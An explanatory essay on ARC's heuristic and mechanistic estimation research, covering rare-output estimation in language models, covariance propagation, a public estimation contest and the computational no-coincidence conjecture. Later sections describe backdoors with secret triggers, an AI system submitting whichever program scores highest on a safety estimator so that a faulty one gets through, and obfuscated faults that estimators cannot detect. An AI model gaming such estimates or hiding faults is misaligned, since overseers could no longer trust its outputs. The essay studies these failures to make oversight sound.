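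Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. To shorten a proof, they replaced a table of weights with a simple pattern, such as "larger numbers get more attention", plus whatever the pattern left out. These leftovers had no obvious structure, so the proof had to allow for the worst case, in which all of them pushed towards the wrong answer. Each layer of the calculation then amplified the allowance from the one before.

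Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 points, and 1,000 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.01. In the worst case, they shift the result by 10 points, so the proof fails. But if their signs are independent, a typical shift is only about 0.3 points, and the chance of a shift large enough to reverse the answer is less than one in a billion. A heuristic estimator could use the second calculation, but it would be wrong if the signs are related.

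### Rare outputs of language models

Gabriel Wu, whose thesis contains the sudoku estimates, also worked with Jacob Hilton on estimating how often language models produce rare outputs. Their models had one to four layers. Such a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, and in these experiments it output the token with the highest logit. Wu and Hilton drew the tokens of each prompt independently from specified distributions and estimated how often the model would output a particular token.

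They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion (2³²) runs. Each method could use only 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs, so an event with probability 10⁻⁹ had about one chance in 15,000 of appearing.

One family of methods was importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more common and then corrects for the bias. Suppose the output appears only when three particular tokens occur in the prompt, each with probability 1/1,000. Its probability is then 10⁻⁹. If we instead draw each token half the time, the output appears in one run out of eight. We weight each appearance by (1/500)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹, so the average is the correct 10⁻⁹. It is hard to find which inputs to favour. One of Wu and Hilton's two versions used gradients, which measure how the logits respond to small changes in the input, and the other took a random walk towards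 promising prompts.

The other family, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and predicts the rare cases from the common ones. The simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. If a gap of zero is six standard deviations above the average, the estimated probability is about 10⁻⁹. A more elaborate version splits the model's internal state into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine any value of one part with any value of the other, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases.

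To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton needed a score that treats small probabilities seriously, which the Brier score does not. They used the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An exact estimate has a loss of 0. The loss is about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, about 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero.

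Importance sampling did best, though Wu reports that activation extrapolation still did much better than naive sampling. These results only modestly support reasoning from structure, because the winning methods used the models' internals to choose better tests. Those methods also need a way to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, so they would fail on a model that misbehaved only when given a secret 256-bit code.

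### Following activations through a layer

The same thesis introduces deduction-projection estimators, which don't need to find a triggering input. They track a description of all the inputs through the network, one layer at a time. The deduction step computes exactly how a layer changes the description. The result is usually too complicated to use for the next layer, so the projection step replaces it with the closest description of some simple type, such as a bell curve.

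Suppose a tiny network takes one input, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The second layer subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU. We want the average output.

1. After the first ReLU, exact formulas give an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341.
2. Half the values are now exactly 0, so the true distribution is no longer a bell curve. The estimator replaces it with a bell curve that has the same average and variance.
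3. Subtracting 1 lowers the average to −0.601 and leaves the variance alone.
4. The formula for a ReLU applied to this bell curve gives an average output of 0.046.

The true answer is 0.083. About 50 random runs would usually come as close, so on this network sampling wins easily.

Wide networks suit the method much better. Each neuron adds up the outputs of hundreds of others, and the distribution of such a sum tends to be close to a bell curve even when those of its parts are not. The estimator must also track how the neurons vary together, and Wu calls this version covariance propagation. The method also has a clear advantage over sampling on rare events. If a network outputs ReLU(x − 10), its output is above zero for less than one in 10²³ inputs. Sampling can't distinguish this network from one that always outputs zero, but the formula gives the small probability directly.

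Wu also used an estimator of this family to train small networks on a toy task. Measured accuracy doesn't show which way to adjust the weights, because a tiny change to them usually leaves every sampled answer the same. The estimate changes smoothly, so it can serve as a training target. It often led to higher accuracy than the standard target, though only on very small classifiers.

### Matching sampling on random networks

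In 2025 ARC set a formal goal for competing with sampling, called the matching sampling principle. If we run a network N times and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, some estimator can do at least as well in about the same computing time, given an explanation of the network that is not much longer than its list of weights. An explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires good estimates on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.

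The estimator also has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition, but the term means roughly what Christiano and colleagues called "deductive", so results on some inputs don't count as evidence about the rest. An essay by Mike Winer of ARC gives the example of estimating the average score of the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, as in Pólya's conjecture. A sampler that averages the scores of 1,000 numbers will typically be off by about 0.03. A mechanistic estimator uses zero as the default average for unchecked scores, so 1,000 checks barely move its estimate from zero. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is far better. But if the default had been badly wrong, the 1,000 checks would not have corrected it, and someone would have had to supply an argument.

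ARC aims only to match sampling because some systems have little structure to exploit. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, but its output depends only on the first ten, with no pattern. An estimator that uses this fact still has to check all 1,024 settings of those ten bits. If it has time to check only 512, it will do slightly better than a sampler.

By late 2025, ARC reported that its methods matched sampling on several random problems. One was to estimate the probability that a random point lies on the correct side of every plane in a set of random planes. ARC's algorithm for this problem adds one plane at a time and keeps a simple polynomial approximation of the region so far. More computation allows a more detailed approximation. Related methods estimate how often a random logical formula is true, and the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1.

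The most detailed results are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average outputs of MLPs with random weights. Their method extends covariance propagation with higher cumulants, numbers that describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but should reduce the error.

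The tested networks had 256 neurons per layer, and their true averages came from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random runs. The table compares the best versions of the method with sampling that uses the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Result against random sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

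The advantage was larger for rare events. On networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues estimated the chance that an internal value would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,700 runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. The new method had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

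They also proved that for networks of any fixed depth, their method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width, if the network is wide enough and the target error is small enough. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The current code also spends most of its running time on minor operations that add little to the count of arithmetic operations, so running time falls by less than that count does.

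Nobody knows yet whether such methods can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is very small. ARC's main progress on trained networks has been on those with a single, extremely wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the final weights. In these networks, the largest cumulants may be high-order ones, so dropping those may ruin the estimate. ARC had a partial solution to this problem in 2025.

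### A contest open to samplers

In May 2026, ARC opened its problem to the public, offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods. It acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. The contest platform, AIcrowd, counted arithmetic operations so that faster hardware would not help. The example task had eight layers of 256 neurons and a budget of about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, enough to run the network roughly 32,000 times.

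In the first competitive phase, which used 32 layers, one team's experience favored sampling over deduction. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how the team began with covariance propagation, lost to naive sampling, and ended with an improved sampler that scored 23 times better. The improvements were standard. For instance, an antithetic sampler runs every input together with its negative so that some of the errors cancel. This uses the symmetry of the inputs and requires no understanding of the network.

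Published accounts are a poor guide to the whole contest. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that one contestant examined 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own. Nearly all of those 864 had no public description, so they may have used either approach.

The second phase used wider and shallower networks, with 1,024 neurons in each of 16 layers. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that cut the baseline score by about a quarter by weighting covariance propagation at 75% and an antithetic sampler at 25%. A mixture can beat both of its parts when their errors are not closely related. That is a good reason to use both approaches if the only goal is the best estimate, and it weakens the idea that one has to replace the other.

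### Explaining trained networks

All of these networks had random weights. ARC's larger aim is to estimate how often a trained AI system would do something catastrophic. It hopes to build an explanation of the system during training, use it to make this estimate, and train the system until the estimate is very low. UK AISI's Alignment Project has funded part of the work.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned that year as executive director, says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant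 chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at ARC, gives several reasons to doubt that the explanations can be found. One is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and analysing the weights can't explain why the text did. If an explanation may treat such facts as given, it needs a rule for which ones. Otherwise "The model behaves well whenever we ask it to" might be accepted as a regularity in the data, even though it is the claim that needs examining.

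Matolcsi's other main worry is wasted effort. A model might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity explains both. A search that rewards better explanations might then end up rediscovering gravity. It could use far more compute than training the model did and still miss the deceptive behaviour it was meant to find.

ARC answers the first doubt by separating the data from the network. We can learn from samples how often people ask for homework help, because those frequencies weren't tuned to mislead us. Training may have tuned the weights to look good to us, so everything the network computes from the data needs a mechanistic explanation. As for the doubt about wasted effort, ARC now expects that an explanation about as long as the list of weights will cover the structure that training created. The estimator would handle patternless details by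 spending more time on each question.

These replies make the plan easier to test, since ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational task by calling some behaviour a brute fact. But they also make the plan depend more on a step that nobody has carried out. Winer writes in ARC's essay that the team does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC also concedes that good estimates are hard to get even for tiny trained networks.

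### A test that would settle the dispute

Success on random networks can't settle the question, because training creates the structure that ARC hopes to exploit. A decisive test needs a trained model of useful size, and events that are too rare for ordinary sampling but common enough for someone to check.

Testing can measure very small probabilities with a feasible amount of computation. For a language model with a billion weights and a fixed procedure that generates random 32-token prompts, a hundred billion runs would measure a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10%. That would take roughly 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, about 2% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

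1. The organisers train several such models and keep full records of the training, since ARC's method needs them. In some models they plant a rare behaviour whose trigger is hard to find by searching.
2. They choose several hundred rare outputs, including the planted ones, and measure their true probabilities in secret.
3. Each method gets computing time worth a million runs per question. The rivals to mechanistic estimation should include importance sampling and the best samplers from ARC's contest.
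4. The organisers score every estimate with a measure such as the Itakura–Saito loss, and report separately what it cost to build the explanation.

The separate figure for compute matters because ARC would accept an explanation that takes as much compute as training itself. That might be worthwhile if one explanation answered thousands of questions, but not if it answered only a few.

If the mechanistic estimates were clearly better than every sampler's, including on the planted behaviours, it would be hard to argue that deduction short of proof adds little. If importance sampling did equally well throughout, an engineer would have no reason to put work into the explanation. The planted behaviours would be the most informative test, because a sampler that can't find the trigger will estimate a probability near zero.

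## Whether arguments short of proof can be found and trusted

Paul Christiano's first bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Many mathematicians similarly expect a striking pattern in mathematics to have a reason, even if nobody can prove that the pattern holds. If the same is true of software, an engineer who has neither proved nor refuted a property can look for a reason that is easier to find than a proof. But she also has to decide whether to trust the reasons that other people show her, because those people may have picked them to persuade her.

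### Reasons without proofs

In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4. Below 100, for example, 13 primes leave 3 and 11 leave 1. The primes that leave 1 don't outnumber those that leave 3 until 26,861.

We would expect this bias if primes and their powers, taken together, divided evenly between the two remainders. The square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves would have to leave 3 more often to compensate. Mathematicians can turn this argument into a proof only by assuming unproved strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues believe that many decades passed before anyone recognised the argument.

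Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, argues that when mathematicians call an unproved statement likely, they are mainly judging whether there is a reason for it. He relies on a "no-miracle" principle, which holds that a surprising mathematical statement won't be true unless there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies this to the digits of pi. If 11% of them were 3s, the first million would contain about 110,000, while a random sequence would nearly always come within 1,000 of 100,000. Nobody has seen such an excess or can think of a reason why one would appear only later. Mathematicians therefore expect the share to be 10%.

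Gowers limits the principle to statements that meet his criteria for being natural enough. Without a limit, we could easily construct coincidences that have no reason. For example, some run of ten digits has to appear at the 1,001st place of pi, although any given run had only one chance in ten billion of appearing there. Hilton suggests using the length of the statement instead. Ten bits can describe about 1,000 different statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true by luck, and we shouldn't expect a reason for those. We should expect a reason only when the probability of a coincidence is far smaller than one divided by the number of statements of that length.

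By this standard, the hashed version of the 20-bit program doesn't need a special reason to be free of errors, because its estimated chance of having none was already 99.6%. A program would need such a reason if it handled a trillion inputs, each with an apparent one-in-a-million chance of failing, and none failed.

### How many conjectures have a heuristic argument

Christiano and colleagues sampled at random from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, and looked for an argument short of proof that convinced them. They put the share of problems with such an argument at more than 75%, which is a rough measure of how often these arguments are available.

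About 30% of the conjectures follow from a single model proposed by Harald Cramér, which treats each number x above 1 as prime with probability 1/ln x. The model can be applied to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Paseau (2023) uses as a case study in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*. Under Cramér's model, one million should be the sum of two primes in about 2,600 ways. If these ways are independent, the chance that there are none is about e^(−2,600), and it shrinks for larger numbers.

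Another 6% or so follow from counting how many solutions an equation should have, and many of the rest need individual arguments. The failures were mostly advanced statements that the researchers could not assess, and they guess that an expert could find arguments for more than 90%.

They acknowledge that they had no formal standard for a convincing argument and no measure of how often someone could argue just as well for a false claim. I would add that the list isn't a fair sample of true statements. Mathematicians often propose a conjecture because a heuristic argument already supports it. A better survey would mix true and false statements without telling the judges which were which.

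The Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case. It states that for every multiple of 4, there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. For size 16, if the 120 pairs of rows are treated as independent, the expected number of such tables is about 0.00000002. Yet a simple doubling method produces one for every power of 2, including 16. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the full conjecture, but David Matolcsi reports that ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument for it and found none.

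A convincing argument may also exist where there is no proof. Christiano and colleagues imagine a complicated function f that returns 0 or 1 with no pattern or bias. One claim about f is that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1s. If the values behave like coin tosses, the chance that this claim fails for any such N is less than one in 10²⁸. But a proof would need to use some structure in f, and f has none. Christiano and colleagues suspect that true but unprovable statements of this ordinary kind are common.

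### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute. Eric Neyman of ARC proposed a precise version for reversible circuits, in which every gate sends different inputs to different outputs, so we can always recover the input from the output. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

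For n = 20, about a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in twenty zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all 60-bit strings, about a million of those inputs should give outputs that also end in twenty zeros. The chance that none does is about e^(−1,048,576), which is less than 1 in 10^455,000. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, each chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. With n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so we wouldn't expect even one of them to have P by chance.

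Some circuits do have P, for obvious reasons. A circuit that flips every bit turns twenty final zeros into twenty ones. Neyman's idea is that every circuit with P has some structure that accounts for it, and that a short text can point this structure out. The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input, such that:

1. For every circuit with P, some advice string makes V accept, and the length of that string is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
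2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

V may therefore accept some circuits that lack P, which a proof checker must never do. If V accepted no such circuits, the advice strings would be short proofs, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would imply that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think that is false.

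The allowance for error is larger than it may look. A circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern should have P about 37% of the time. V must accept every such circuit that has P, but it has no obvious way to tell which ones do, so it may have to accept them all, including the roughly 63% that lack P.

We can translate the engineer's own property into this form using a circuit that takes three 20-bit blocks, x, y and z. If x triggers an error in her program, the circuit changes nothing. Otherwise, it flips every bit of z. When z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when x triggers an error. So the circuit has property P exactly when no input triggers an error.

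However, the conjecture would not help her much, even if it is true. Circuits of this form are a tiny fraction of all random circuits, so a verifier could accept all of them, whether or not the program was correct, and still meet both conditions. She would need a verifier that is selective about programs people actually write.

She would also need someone to find the advice string, since the conjecture concerns only whether one exists. Christiano's second, less likely bet is about whether it can be found.

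### Attempts to prove or refute it

ARC's earlier versions had flaws. One used ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. A verifier could satisfy that version by testing a few random inputs and ignoring the advice. Many random circuits of this kind also give the same output on every input, so the property isn't surprising. ARC knows of no such flaw in the reversible version, but that version relies on the unproved assumption that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles. Cryptographers make similar assumptions, and Canetti, Chamon and colleagues use one in a proposal for disguising how programs work.

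ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have P by luck. It is also hard to refute by example. Anyone who offers a family of circuits as counterexamples must prove that they all have P, and a verifier could accept that proof as advice. An indirect refutation might still succeed by showing, without identifying the circuit, that every verifier fails on some circuit.

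*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Each round of the argument removes at least a fixed share of the circuits that the verifier wrongly accepts. If the share were half, fourteen rounds would reduce an error rate of 1% to below one in a million. It isn't clear why the extra assumption should hold. If each round required few enough resources, the method would eventually remove every error, and the conjecture would again be equivalent to NP = coNP.

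There is little evidence so far on whether the conjecture is true. ARC examined small circuits with property P and found that the reason they had it was obvious, but this may not hold for larger circuits. The informal working notes *refuting NCP* look for a counterexample, and at one point ask why the conjecture isn't simply true by the union bound. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. ARC writes that a refutation might cause it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and to change direction, unless the refutation only exploited a flaw in the conjecture's wording.

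### True arguments that mislead

Even if good arguments exist, someone has to choose which ones to present. That choice doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but an argument that only shifts an estimate can mislead even if it contains no mistakes.

Let S be the sum of 100 terms, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Before we see any terms, the best estimate of S is 0. An advocate who wants S to look large calculates all 100 and finds 45 positive terms and 55 negative ones, so S is −10. The advocate shows us only 20 of the positive terms, and we check that they are correct. An estimator that counts every unseen term as 0 then changes its estimate from 0 to 20, which is further from the true value.

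What we should conclude depends on how the advocate chose the terms:

| How the 20 positive terms were chosen | Best estimate of the other 80 | Best estimate of S |
|---|---|---|
| At random, and all happened to be positive | 0 | 20 |
| From the positive terms, after looking at all 100 | −20 | 0 |
| They are all the positive terms there are | −80 | −60 |

In the second row, we expect about 50 of the 100 terms to be positive. If the advocate shows us 20 of those, about 30 of the hidden terms are positive and 50 are negative, so the hidden terms sum to about −20. The advocate could almost always have found 20 positive terms, so seeing them gives us practically no information.

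Used as a proof, the same evidence supports a weaker conclusion, but one that holds however the advocate chose the terms. Twenty positive terms prove that S is at least 20 − 80 = −60.

The problem grows with the number of terms. A sum of a million such terms is typically within about 1,000 of zero, but an advocate who revealed only the positive terms could raise the naive estimate to about 500,000. Christiano and colleagues accept that no estimator of the kind they want can avoid this, because it receives only the arguments, with no information about who selected them.

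### Programs written to earn a high estimate

People can select programs as well as arguments. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 versions of a program and submits the one with the highest estimate. For 990 versions, the estimator gives a 95% probability that no input causes a failure, and 95% of them are free of errors. In the other ten, two parts of the code interact in a way the estimator doesn't account for. It gives those ten 99.6%, but all ten are faulty, so the system submits a faulty program.

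The submitted program always comes from the faulty ten, even though the estimator looks well calibrated over the whole batch, with an average estimate of about 95% and about 94% of the programs correct. This happens even if the AI system intends no harm, because choosing the highest score is enough. ARC's plan to train an AI system until its estimated chance of catastrophe is very low would put similar pressure on the estimate.

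A programmer who does intend harm can hide a fault with two cryptographic tools, as Christiano and colleagues describe. The first is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The second is an obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly recover how it works. The programmer starts with a correct program and adds a fault that occurs only if the one-way function, applied to a 0 followed by the input, gives all zeros. Depending on the function, either exactly one input meets this condition or none does. After obfuscation, nobody can feasibly tell the version with one failing input from the original.

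Therefore, no estimator that runs in reasonable time can distinguish the two programs by examining their code. If it gives the sound one a high probability, it will give the faulty one about the same. A proof checker would return UNKNOWN for both. But the honest programmer knows how the obfuscated code was produced and may be able to supply a proof with it, which the dishonest programmer can't do.

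### Possible remedies

One proposal lets opponents add their own arguments. In the example with 100 terms, an opponent could show 20 negative terms and bring the estimate back to 0. This works because each side's arguments are equally strong.

Christiano and colleagues show that a debate can give a wrong estimate of a sum. Suppose 30 terms are worth +2 and 60 are worth −1, so the sum is 0. Two debaters take turns revealing one term each, one choosing positive terms and the other negative. The estimate is 40 − 20 = +20 after 20 turns each, and +30 after 30 turns each. It returns to 0 only after the second debater reveals the remaining 30 negative terms, when the whole sum has been calculated. For a similar infinite series with a finite total, the estimate grows without limit.

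Proven bounds on a quantity don't guarantee that estimates of it will converge either. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but carefully chosen arguments can repeatedly push the estimate close to either end. They think these failures affect only badly behaved quantities. If the failures also affected ordinary ones, they say, it would call their whole project into question.

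Another remedy is to model how the arguments were chosen, as in the table. Christiano and colleagues say that a robust estimate would need this, but they offer no method. The engineer would have to know what the advocate looked at before choosing, and a wrong guess could change her answer from −60 to 20. A simpler remedy is for the engineer to choose the terms herself. If she picks 20 of the 100 at random, she can safely count the rest as 0, though she learns only a little about the sum. For programs, she could draw one of the 1,000 versions at random instead of taking the one with the highest score, but she would give up the benefit of searching for a better program.

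A third possibility is to demand proof wherever an adversary might be at work and use estimates elsewhere. The closest basis for this in Christiano and colleagues' work is their requirement that no argument can push an estimate below a proven limit. Suppose an outside contractor wrote the 20-bit program's code for inputs that begin with 11110, and a trusted colleague wrote the code for those that begin with 11111. The engineer could insist on a proof of lemma A, which covers the contractor's inputs, and accept an estimate of 99.8% for lemma B. The property would then also have a probability of 99.8%.

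Christiano and colleagues don't analyse such a division. The division would fail if the contractor's code could change data that the colleague's code relied on, so the engineer would also need a proof that the two parts can't interfere with each other. The division also offers no protection if an AI system wrote the whole program to maximise the estimate, unless she demands a proof of everything.

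A fair test of any of these remedies would need people trying to defeat it. Organisers could collect several thousand programs and offer a reward to anyone who obtained an estimate above 99% for a property they knew to be false. Some contestants would choose the arguments, others would write the programs, and all would know how the remedy worked. The remedy would pass if about 99% of the properties with estimates near 99% still turned out to be true. To test the division between proof and estimate, contestants should also be allowed to hide faults in the parts the engineer had decided to trust.
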